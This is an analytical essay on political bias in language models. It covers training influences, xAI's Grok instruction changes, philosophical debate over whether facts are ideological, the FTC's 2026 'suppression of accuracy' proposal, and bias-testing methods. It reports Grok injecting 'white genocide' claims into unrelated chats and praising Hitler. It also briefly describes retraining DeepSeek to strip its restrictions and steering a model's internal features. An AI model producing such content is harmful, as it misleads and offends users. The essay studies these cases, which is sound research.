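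Even that large shift may mean that post-training taught the model to give neutral answers rather than to favor democracy. The base model strongly agreed with every statement on the sexism scale and scored 68 out of 72 on right-wing authoritarianism, where agreement generally raises the score. A model that agreed with everything would score about the same. The post-trained model scored 40 on authoritarianism, exactly the midpoint, and gave a neutral answer about wanting a mighty leader.

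*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) found something similar when it gave the same two versions of Llama 84 unfinished sentences. The base model took whichever side the sentence seemed to call for. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but also called Donald Trump's presidency a disaster for the environment. The post-trained version described the policy and listed aspects of the presidency. Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from forcing models to choose. This could explain part of the gap between questionnaires and ordinary use, but not Rozado's policy recommendations, which the models wrote freely.

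Post-training therefore doesn't seem to undo a left lean, and it may well strengthen one. The evidence that the same is true of liberal-democratic values is weaker, because none of these comparisons includes separate results for elections, courts or a free press.

### Example dialogues can matter more than ratings

The example dialogues used to train models may contribute more to their political leanings than human feedback, which is usually blamed. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked small Llama and Qwen models through post-training with 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. Training one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the neutral share of its answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training. Training it on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions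 and answers, raised the share that supported immigration by 15 points. People generally use both collections to teach models to follow instructions rather than to hold opinions.

The ratings that followed had less effect, because the two answers in a standard pair usually differ in style and not in political position. Bhatia and colleagues call the remaining changes minimal, which slightly understates them, since one method raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. Ratings can change a model's politics if the paired answers differ politically. When Bhatia and colleagues made pairs that took opposite sides, one method raised support for immigration by 53 points.

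In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in eleven different proportions. On the subjects covered in training, the models favored the majority group by more than its share of the data. Letting the models reason before answering reduced this effect. A second round of training on balanced example answers could remove an existing preference, but training on balanced rated pairs left it almost unchanged, so developers who want to undo a political lean may need better example answers as well as more ratings.

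Smaller models can also pick up a larger model's preferences by training on its output. Liu and colleagues found that this happened even when the output contained no explicit opinion questions. This makes it more plausible that other companies' models inherited ChatGPT's lean, as Rozado suggested.

Training a model on a narrow set of examples can shift its politics on other topics. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, defensible answers from a free-market perspective. The model also moved right on criminal justice and the environment. Left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it left. A bank that trains a chatbot on its economists' reports could unintentionally change the chatbot's politics.

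### What developers write down

Anthropic began using written principles in 2022. Its model criticized and rewrote its own answers to fit a principle, and Anthropic then trained it on the rewritten versions. Next, a model chose between pairs of answers according to a principle, and Anthropic trained the reward model on those choices. A single sentence in the written principles can therefore affect many thousands of comparisons.

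Anthropic took some of the principles it published in 2023 from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. One favored answers that respect freedom of thought, expression and assembly. Another covered the rights to participate in government and to have health care, education and an adequate standard of living. Principles like these could push a model both toward liberal-democratic values and, by American standards, toward the left. The list also included a principle favoring answers that a non-Western audience would be less likely to find offensive. Anthropic's current constitution still supports democratic institutions but includes much longer explanations of the reasoning behind it.

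OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, puts more emphasis on objectivity. Under it, models should present the significant views on a contested question, but should say plainly that violations of fundamental human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes how the company tests for bias. The company wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, in versions that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions caused more bias than charged conservative ones.

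In its test, OpenAI used one of its own models as the grader and its own definition of bias, which includes expressing a political opinion as the model's own. Eight months later, GPT-5.5 gave the most one-sided answers in the *Washington Post*'s test. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but a written commitment to objectivity hasn't ensured balanced answers.

It is also hard to tell how much these documents add to the liberal-democratic values that models express. Russia's GigaChat gave free elections and a free press the highest ratings, and there is no reason to think that Sberbank trained it on anything like Anthropic's principles. The shared text, or dialogues copied from Western chatbots, may be enough to produce such ratings.

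### Changing Grok's instructions

xAI's Grok shows how quickly a company can change a chatbot's politics, and how poorly it can control the result. In May 2025, Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the hidden instructions and began publishing them.

That July, the published instructions told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Adolf Hitler on X. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness but mainly blamed a software update that restored older instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people. Neither set of instructions mentioned Hitler. A short instruction about tone can apparently bring out a whole character that the model has learned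 from its training text, much as Graham and colleagues' economics answers did.

The *New York Times* tested successive versions of Grok's instructions that summer. By mid-July, the instructions had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of a set of political questions and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues.

Later versions of Grok stayed to the right of their competitors, so xAI evidently made a lasting difference. Grok 4.3 still leaned left in the *Post*'s test, however. There is also no sign that moving right made Grok less favorable to democracy. Of the eight models that rated world leaders, an earlier version of Grok favored democratic leaders by the widest margin.

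### What Chinese developers have changed

Chinese developers have made narrower changes, partly because of government rules on what models may say. DeepSeek's answers about China, which range from refusals to declarations of support for Xi Jinping, differ greatly from what the web as a whole would suggest. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi cite a 2024 study that found differences between the domestic and international versions of Chinese models, so the restrictions may also depend on the audience.

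Such restrictions can be fairly easy to remove. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions on about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors, which it could do because DeepSeek had published the model's weights. Tam's work on Llama offers a possible explanation, because post-training had changed what that model usually wrote without erasing what it had learned. After post-training, she could still find a direction in the model's internal numbers that separated Republican from Democratic text, and strengthening it made the model write partisan text again.

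DeepSeek's special treatment of China doesn't extend to its answers about government in general. Its near-perfect scores on Pew's questions about democratic institutions might mean that the influence of shared web text is hard to override. But the developers may never have tried to make their models reject a free press in principle, in which case the scores don't show whether they would have succeeded.

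## Whether factual knowledge can be ideological

The main reply to the overrepresentation argument, that factual knowledge is not ideological, rests on three premises:

1. Whether a factual claim is true does not depend on anyone's values.
2. Reporting well-supported facts is therefore not ideological.
3. Much of the skew that researchers find in models consists of such reporting.

An answer is "ideological" here if it is determined by a belief about how society should work rather than by the evidence. If the argument is right, pulling a model toward average world opinion would mostly make its answers less well informed.

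### Words that describe and judge

Doubts about the first premise usually start with the philosopher Bernard Williams. His *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) discusses words such as "treachery", "brutality" and "courage", which philosophers call thick concepts. Calling an act "treachery" condemns it and also conveys that somebody betrayed a trust, whereas "wrong", a thin concept, condemns it but conveys almost nothing else. Hilary Putnam argued in 2002 that nobody can cleanly separate the description from the judgment in a word like "cruel". Political writing is full of such words, including "censorship", "persecution", "regime" and "propaganda".

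The natural reply, which Williams rejected, is that "censorship" means that a government stopped a publication, plus an attitude of disapproval that a speaker can drop. He thought someone who didn't share the attitude couldn't tell which new cases the word covers. For example, nearly every government forbids newspapers to print troop movements in wartime, and many people wouldn't call that censorship. Their use of the word depends partly on which restrictions they think are unjustified.

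That is a serious problem for a theory of meaning but a smaller one for a chatbot, which needs only a substitute for the word, not an exact translation. Supporters and opponents of Hong Kong's national security law can both accept, for example, that in June 2021 the authorities froze the assets of the newspaper *Apple Daily* and arrested senior staff, and that the paper closed about a week later. The first premise therefore holds for plain descriptions. But models learn from text that uses the thick words, and they use them too, so much of what they write about politics is not plain description.

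### Choosing among true statements

The second premise has a different weakness. A model can mislead without writing anything false. One short account of Singapore might mention its very high income per person, low crime and excellent schools. Another might mention that the People's Action Party has won every general election since 1959, and that the party's leaders have repeatedly sued critics for defamation. Both accounts would be accurate, but someone who read only the first would come away with a very different opinion of the country from someone who read only the second.

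Wording can also change people's choices, even when the facts are identical. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described the first program as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When they described it as one in which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it.

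Defenders of the premise can answer that the question determines which facts belong in the reply. If someone asks how Singapore chooses its government, an answer that leaves out the ruling party's unbroken record of election wins is poor by any standard. This argument works well for narrow questions but poorly for broad ones like "Tell me about Singapore", where the model has to rely on some idea of what matters about a country. A model trained on Western reference works will probably include political rights, while one trained on a development ministry's reports might start with housing.

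Reporting well-supported facts is not ideological as long as the model chooses them by the same rule for every country and party. A model that brings up prisons whenever someone asks about China but never when someone asks about the United States would fail this condition, even if all its figures were right.

### How much evidence is enough

Evidence rarely proves a claim beyond all doubt, so someone has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this decision depends on values. A scientist should demand much stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects, because a mistake about the drug would be far worse. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

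A little arithmetic shows how it applies to a chatbot. Suppose that stating a false claim does harm F, that withholding a true one does harm M, and that the claim has probability p of being true. Stating it does less expected harm than withholding it when (1 − p)F < pM, which gives

p > F/(F + M)

Two developers who agree about all the evidence can still build models that give different answers. For example, the evidence might make it 80 percent likely that a government rigged an election. A developer who thinks a false accusation is as bad as failing to report a rigged election should let the model state the claim, because the threshold for stating it is 50 percent, but one who thinks a false accusation is nine times as bad should not, because that raises the threshold to 90 percent.

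Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject claims, because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. He pointed out that the same batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, so no single threshold for acceptance would suit everyone who used the result. His reply suits language models rather well, because a model can write "probably, about 80 percent" as easily as "yes", and researchers can check such probabilities by scoring the model on forecasts.

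Rudner had anticipated this answer, and said that a scientist who reports a probability of 80 percent has still accepted a claim, that the probability is 80 percent. His objection is weaker than it looks, because one can hold a probability loosely and revise it without declaring it established. Heather Douglas made a better objection in 2000, based on studies of the chemical dioxin in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed cancer. They had to classify the unclear slides before anyone could calculate a probability, and someone more worried about missing a poison might reasonably classify more of them as cancer.

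News reports contain many decisions of this kind. One editor prints "fraud" after hearing from two witnesses, and another waits for a court ruling. A model that learns from both newspapers picks up their thresholds for evidence along with their facts, and giving its own answer as a percentage doesn't remove the influence of those thresholds. But inductive risk matters most when the evidence is mixed. If a claim is 99.9 percent likely to be true, almost any reasonable view of how bad a mistake would be leads to the same answer.

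### Five questions, from fact to value

Most political questions combine facts, classifications and values, in different proportions.

| Question | Fact | Classification | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who won the 2020 US presidential election? | The votes counted in each state | What the Constitution counts as winning | None |
| Is China an autocracy? | Who may run, who may vote and what newspapers may print | Where autocracy begins | The disapproval that the word usually carries |
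| Does democracy raise economic growth? | Incomes before and after countries democratize | Which countries count as democracies, and from when | Almost none, though people may care more or less about growth |
| Does a minimum wage cost jobs? | Employment in places that raised it and places that didn't | Which places are comparable, and whether shorter hours count as a loss | How to weigh lost jobs against higher pay |
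| Should elections be free? | What free elections lead to | What makes an election free | Whether people are entitled to choose their government |

Joe Biden won the 2020 election with 306 electoral votes to Donald Trump's 232. For years afterward, polls found that roughly three in ten Americans believed Biden had won through fraud. A model's answer that Biden won therefore conflicts with the views of a large group of people, nearly all on one side of politics, even though the answer involves no value judgment. A study that compared the model's answers with American public opinion would still record a skew.

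Whether China is an autocracy depends on the definition. V-Dem calls a country a closed autocracy if it doesn't hold multiparty elections for its leader or legislature, and China doesn't. In 2023, the National People's Congress gave Xi Jinping a third term as president by 2,952 votes to none, and he had no opponent. The Chinese government calls its system "whole-process people's democracy", by which it means consultation and results rather than competition between parties. A model that answers "yes, because no other party may compete for power" gives a classification that readers can check and that most political scientists use. The word "autocracy" still implies disapproval, but the model's reason doesn't depend on it.

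On growth, the best-known study is *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, which Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson published in 2019. They followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and compared countries that became democratic with countries that didn't, after allowing for each country's income in the preceding years. (New democracies often start in an economic slump, so a comparison without this step could be badly wrong.) Their main estimate is that income per person is about 0.79 percent higher in the first year, and that roughly 96.3 percent of a gain carries over from each year to the next. The long-run gain is therefore

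0.79/(1 − 0.963) ≈ 21 percent

A small change in the carryover rate makes a large difference. At 95 percent, the same first-year effect would add up to only 16 percent. Markus Eberhardt, who allowed the effect to differ between countries, later put the average at around 10 percent. Earlier work by Robert Barro had found little overall effect or a slightly negative one. But autocracies tend to exaggerate their growth, so official figures may hide part of democracy's advantage. A model should answer that democracy probably helps growth and that the size of the effect is disputed, because a simple yes is overconfident in a liberal-democratic direction.

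Economists have long argued about the minimum wage. In 2019, Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube, Attila Lindner and Ben Zipperer examined 138 state minimum-wage increases in the United States and found that the number of low-wage jobs hardly changed over the following five years. David Neumark and Peter Shirley reviewed American studies in 2022 and found that nearly 80 percent estimated some job losses. The Congressional Budget Office projected in 2021 that a federal minimum of $15 would eliminate 1.4 million jobs and lift 900,000 people out of poverty. Two people could accept both figures and still disagree about the increase, because they weigh job losses and reduced poverty differently. A chatbot that recommends the increase because "the evidence shows it works" hides that value judgment.

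Whether elections should be free is mainly a question of value, although facts bear on it. Evidence that free elections make famines or wars less likely would strengthen the case for them, but only for people who already want fewer famines and wars. Near-universal support for elections in surveys doesn't make the answer a fact. Some philosophers would object to separating facts from values this way. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 62 percent accepted or leaned toward moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. If they are right, "elections should be free" might be objectively true, just as "Biden won" is. But counting ballots couldn't settle it for someone who disagrees, and a developer who wants a model to say it still has to take a side in a moral dispute.

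### How much of the skew is knowledge?

The third premise is false for much of the evidence it describes. No fact could show that homosexuality should be rated 10 out of 10 for justifiability, or that divorce is acceptable. GPT-5.5's support for single-payer healthcare in the *Washington Post*'s test also goes beyond what research on health systems can establish. Most statements on the Political Compass Test are about what people should do.

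The premise is more plausible for judgments of particular governments. When Llama 4 Maverick cited human rights as its reason for not supporting a government, that reason combined a factual claim about what the government does with a judgment that the government shouldn't do it. Most people everywhere disapprove of torture and rigged elections, so a model with ordinary values could express unusually harsh opinions of some governments just because it has more information about them than most people do.

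The same reasoning is harder to apply to left and right. If knowledge pushed people left, informing them should move them left. In 2019, an experiment called America in One Room brought together about 500 voters for a long weekend of balanced briefings and discussion. Republicans became less supportive of harsh immigration measures and Democrats became less supportive of some expensive social programs, so both moved toward the middle. Because the participants also discussed the issues, the experiment didn't test the effect of information alone, but its results don't support the idea that a well-informed model would be far to the left.

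### Training a model only on facts

An experiment has tested the link between truth and political lean in models directly. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training, to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets:

- TruthfulQA, with questions that tempt people or models to repeat common misconceptions;
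- FEVER, with claims about people, places and other subjects taken from Wikipedia;
- SciQ, with science questions;
- 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that they had GPT-4 and Gemini write.

The researchers found political content in about 2 percent of TruthfulQA and under 1 percent of the other datasets, and they removed it before training. They trained small, medium and large versions of Pythia, an open model, on each dataset, and repeated each of the 12 combinations five times. Then they had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same subject.

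In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average. Larger versions usually leaned further left than smaller ones. Three public reward models that other developers had trained on human ratings also gave higher scores to the left-leaning statements.

The lean varied widely by subject. Each number in the table is the study's general effect plus its effect for that subject, and a negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so only the signs and the order within each column are comparable.

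| Subject | Trained on facts | Trained on human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Labor unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Minimum wage | −0.01 | −0.60 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

The table is a poor fit for the explanation that the truth leans left. If that were the cause, the models trained on facts should lean most strongly on climate change, where scientific evidence most clearly favors the factual claims of one side in American politics. Their lean there is close to ordinary, and it is strongest on labor unions, which SciQ presumably doesn't cover. The same training also made the models prefer *right*-leaning statements on the death penalty. Many of the political statements are about what ought to happen, and learning only to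 recognize truth should not make a model prefer either side on those.

Fulay and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that true statements and left-leaning statements share superficial features. For example, if false statements and right-leaning ones both contain "not" more often, a reward model could learn to penalize the word. They trained a simple program that used only sequences of up to three words. On the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, its lean was similar to that of the larger models, which suggests that style explains the result there. On the other three datasets, its lean did not clearly match theirs.

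The wording of the political statements is another possible cause. In one published pair, the left-leaning statement is that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights as any other citizen, and the right-leaning one is that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. The first is milder and harder to disagree with, so a model that had learned to favor unobjectionable sentences might choose it regardless of its politics. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a systematic difference in style between the two sides.

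A third possibility is that the models had learned in pretraining which kinds of writer tend to be careful about facts. Encyclopedias and science textbooks come from institutions whose staff lean left in the United States. Training a model to sound like these writers on science could also make it sound like them on unions. Graham and colleagues' experiment makes this more believable, because training on a narrow set of examples about free-market economics also shifted a model's politics on unrelated subjects. If this is the cause, training on facts would produce a real political lean, but the facts would not be evidence for it. Training the same models to prefer the *false* answers would help test this, because a lean that came from associating factual care with left-leaning writers should then weaken or reverse.

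Later work has mostly debated how to interpret results like this. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025), Thilo Hagendorff contends that models trained to be honest and harmless must lean left, because those goals agree with progressive principles. His argument is conceptual, and it groups honesty with harmlessness when the two need separate treatment. Honesty might favor one side on climate science, but a rule about avoiding harm favors a side only after someone decides what counts as harm, and opponents and supporters of abortion, for instance, disagree about that. A more promising approach is the framework David Rozado and the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed in 2026, which separates a model's viewpoint preferences from its epistemic integrity, or roughly how honestly it handles evidence. The models Fulay and colleagues studied are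 small and now old, so the effect may be different in the models people use.

### Are false claims evenly spread?

If one side of politics spread more falsehoods, an accurate model would contradict that side more often and might look biased against it. Several studies of social media have found such a difference in the United States. A 2024 *Nature* study by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 election. Users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to have been suspended by the following summer as users who had shared a pro-Biden one, but they had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites.

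That finding depends on who rated the sites. Professional fact-checkers could share the politics of other journalists, so Mosleh and colleagues also used ratings from a politically balanced group of ordinary people and from Republicans only. The difference remained in both cases. They found a similar pattern in seven other datasets covering 16 countries in total.

Thomas Renault, Mosleh and David Rand took another approach in 2025, using Community Notes, which lets users of X attach corrections to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Posts by Republicans received such notes 2.3 times as often as posts by Democrats. Volunteers choose which posts to examine, so the system isn't free of bias, but left-leaning raters alone couldn't produce this result.

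The pattern is specific to the populist radical right. Petter Törnberg and Juliana Chueri analyzed 32 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries and found that links to unreliable sites were associated with radical-right populism, but not with right-wing politics or populism alone. Radical-right populist parties are also more likely than other parties to attack courts and the press. A model that rejects their false claims may therefore appear to favor liberal democracy when it is only being accurate.

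Some errors are popular on the left too. In a 2021 survey by the Skeptic Research Center, more than half of respondents who called themselves very liberal thought American police had killed at least 1,000 unarmed Black men in 2019. The databases that track such killings recorded a few dozen at most. Most research on misinformation covers the years since 2016, when Trump dominated American politics, and a study of another period might have found a smaller difference between left and right, or one in the other direction.

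The true political claims that people share can favor one side. R. Kelly Garrett and Robert Bond collected widely shared political news in 2019 and found that about 65 percent of the true claims helped liberals and 10 percent helped conservatives. Of the false claims, 46 percent helped conservatives and 23 percent helped liberals. A model trained on popular news could acquire a political lean from accurate reports alone, because of the selection problem that weakens the second premise. People choose what to share, so these figures don't show that 65 percent of all political facts favor liberals.

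If falsehoods are more common on one political side, a model can be justified in correcting that side more often, but only on those false claims. The fact that conspiracy theories about vaccines are false doesn't justify a preference about healthcare or excuse every left-leaning answer.

### The dispute in American law

This philosophical dispute became a legal one on July 1, 2026, when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Its central claim is that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort a system's outputs to serve undisclosed ideological objectives (FTC, 2026). The commission voted 2–0 for the proposal. President Trump had ordered the FTC in December 2025 to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models".

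The FTC reasons that AI companies have told customers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints" (quoted in Sayyed 2026), so customers expect accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise. One example of deception, quoted in Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answer to a factual question to correct "historical injustices". The FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, and doesn't count these as deception (Inside Privacy 2026). A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its other objectives prominently, rather than in the terms of service.

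The FTC thus assumes that factual answers exist independently of anyone's values. Here a conservative administration uses that premise to accuse models of liberal bias, though people usually invoke it to defend models against that accusation.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign for free expression online, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that there is no "unaltered" baseline that a developer could return a model to. Pretraining captures patterns in how people use language, not a record of what is true, and post-training requires choices about what makes a good answer. They say that accuracy is a property of individual statements and doesn't apply to a model's behavior as a whole, just as it doesn't apply to a search engine's ranking of pages.

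They also make a constitutional argument. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they select and arrange posts, and the three groups think developers do too when they shape a model. They ask us to imagine the FTC telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a warning because newspaper readers expect the truth. A later commission with different politics could use the same power against a model's treatment of climate science or vaccines.

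The groups are right that no stage of training produces a purely factual model, as the evidence on filters, ratings and written principles shows, but this doesn't defeat the FTC's clearest cases. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, because Google had tuned it to show a range of people and hadn't excluded requests where that made no sense. Anyone who knows who served in the German army can see that the pictures were wrong, without needing an unaltered model for comparison.

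The FTC's theory is harder to apply to selection and classification. Suppose a user asks for ten great scientists, and the developer has trained the model to include more women than most such lists do. Everyone on the list could be a great scientist. Whether the list is less accurate depends on what "great" means, which the FTC can't settle by looking it up. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't define where routine safety training ends and ideological steering begins.

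Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that the FTC says companies may break federal law by training chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses. The main practical target of this position is a Colorado law against discrimination by automated systems. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, NCLC, a group that represents low-income consumers, rejects the assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate.

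An older example supports that objection. Amazon built a recruiting program that learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and it marked down résumés that contained the word "women's". The program may have been accurate about whom Amazon used to hire, but it was probably less accurate about who would do the job well, so correcting it would have improved accuracy on the question that mattered. In other cases, correcting for unequal outcomes can make predictions worse, and then a company has to choose between accuracy and some idea of fairness.

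Legal critics found other problems. Sayyed, in comments for the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the theory departs from the FTC's long-standing policy on deception, though he would keep the distinction between steering and hallucination. He also thinks that allowing disclosure undermines the case against state laws. Federal law displaces a state law by implication when a company can't obey both, but a company that follows Colorado's rules and openly says so seems to obey both. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) agrees with the three campaign groups that the FTC misunderstands how developers build models. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) is more sympathetic to the general aim, at least in treating the integrity of AI answers as a consumer protection issue.

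The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on July 31, and at the end of August the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal. Even a final version would have limited legal force. A policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes, and the FTC would still have to persuade a court in an actual case.

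Colorado has replaced its original law with a narrower one that takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC says the new version raises many of the same concerns. PPC Land reports that xAI sued over the original law in April 2026 and that the Justice Department joined the suit. It also reports that a federal court then barred the state from enforcing the original law or any amendment to it until the state finishes writing its rules and the court decides the case, so enforcement may start later than January.

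## How to test for systematic skew

A regulator that accuses a company of biasing its model needs a test that a fair, well-informed model would pass. Political questionnaires are poor tests because they force models to choose and their centers are arbitrary. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* points out that moderate opinions are political positions too, so a better center wouldn't solve the problem. Most newer tests compare how a model treats two sides, or have people on both sides judge its answers.

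### Mirrored requests

Paired prompts are two requests that are identical except for the political side, country or group they concern. A tester might ask a model to argue for the Democrats' approach to healthcare and then, in a new conversation, for the Republicans'. Either answer alone is weak evidence of skew, since the tester asked for a one-sided argument. But three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would suggest a skew toward the first party.

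Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The nine task types include persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The test's main measure, even-handedness, is whether the answers to both requests in a pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The test also recorded how often answers acknowledged the opposing view and how often the tested model refused.

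Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 at 96, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94, GPT-5 at 89 and Llama 4 Maverick at 66. The first four are too close to rank. GPT-5's lower score is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic tested Claude with its usual system message, which includes instructions to be even-handed, and tested GPT-5 without one. Models with similar even-handedness scores can still differ on the other measures. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 percent of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35 percent.

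Later Claude models scored about the same or higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3 percent for that model without a system message, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. On 1,350 pairs, that is equivalent to a drop from about 69 uneven pairs to 23. The gain came mainly from funny stories and requests to persuade the user. Small differences between versions need some caution, because the scores of earlier models shifted slightly when Anthropic changed how its software handled unusual answer formats for the Claude Sonnet 5 tests.

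The even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model favors. Llama's 66 percent means that many of its pairs were uneven, but not that Republicans or Democrats usually got the worse answer. The test also mostly covers American politics, looks at only one reply per conversation, and counts every pair equally, regardless of how much voters care about the topic.

A more basic limitation is that the test expects equal treatment even when one side has better evidence. In *When Roles Fail* (2026), models told to argue for one side abandoned the role when fact-checking contradicted their position. A model that did this in Anthropic's test would lose points for even-handedness, even if the claim it refused to defend was false.

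The main problem in testing for skew toward liberal-democratic values is choosing which sides to compare. A model could help Democrats and Republicans equally well and still write far better essays for independent courts than against them.

### Grading answers against a definition of bias

OpenAI's test from October 2025, with its 500 or so questions, grades each answer separately. The grader, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, looks for five faults, which OpenAI calls axes:

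- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's opinion in political terms, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** adopting the slant of the question and making it stronger.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** leaving out legitimate views when the user hasn't asked for only one side.
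- **Political refusals:** declining a political question without a good reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. OpenAI's own examples of objective answers also scored above zero, so part of any score comes from the strictness of the grading. The separate axes show developers what to fix. Personal opinions, one-sided coverage and escalation were the most common faults, while refusals and invalidation were rare.

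The questions are less useful for comparing sides, because the liberal and conservative versions are not mirror images. In one set about immigration, the mildly liberal question is why conservatives oppose immigrants at the southern border, and the mildly conservative one is what the biggest costs of an open border are. The first calls for a description of conservatives' motives and the second for a list of costs. A difference in scores could therefore come from the questions rather than the model's politics. This also weakens the finding that charged liberal questions make models least objective.

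OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is a poor guide to how often political responses are biased. If one response in 200 were political, for instance, up to 2 percent of political responses could show signs of bias under the same estimate.

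The definition of asymmetric coverage is also hard to apply to liberal-democratic values, because it counts leaving out a view as a fault only if the view is legitimate. Before the grader can detect a skew toward free elections, somebody has to decide whether opposition to free elections is a legitimate view.

### Requests that people actually make

Few people ask a chatbot to compare party platforms in matched pairs. For IssueBench, published in 2025, Paul Röttger and colleagues took political issues and writing requests from logs of real conversations. They combined about 3,900 request templates, such as "write a blog about", with 212 issues, each worded in neutral, favorable and unfavorable terms. This produced 2.49 million prompts, which they used to test eight models, according to *MillStone* (2025). On the issues with polling data, all the models were closer to Democratic voters than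 to Republican ones. The Swedish study of 148,000 texts has much the same structure.

With so many templates, one odd wording can't determine the result. Because the requests are realistic, the findings are also more likely to describe what users encounter. But chat logs reflect their users' interests. If few users ask about judges in Turkey or newspapers in Vietnam, even a large test built from the logs will contain few such requests.

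### Asking people on both sides

Another approach is to ask users which way models' answers lean. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) did this in the large American survey that Khetan and Khetan cite, showing people models' answers to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant. People on both sides of a controversy tend to see even balanced reporting as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. That effect could explain the Republicans' perception, but it predicts that Democrats would see a slant to the right.

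According to the Hoover Institution, telling models to be neutral reduced the slant that people perceived, apparently because the models then used more ambivalent words. Ratings of slant need a separate check of accuracy, because an answer that says "some people dispute" the result of a fairly counted election may seem less slanted to readers and still be a worse answer.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes judging neutrality by people's approval rather than by perceived slant. Researchers would survey people on each side of a controversy and ask whether an answer fairly represents their view alongside others. The best answer is the one with the highest approval among those that each side approves at the same rate. Stray calls this maximum equal approval and presents it as a measurable version of Wikipedia's neutrality policy.

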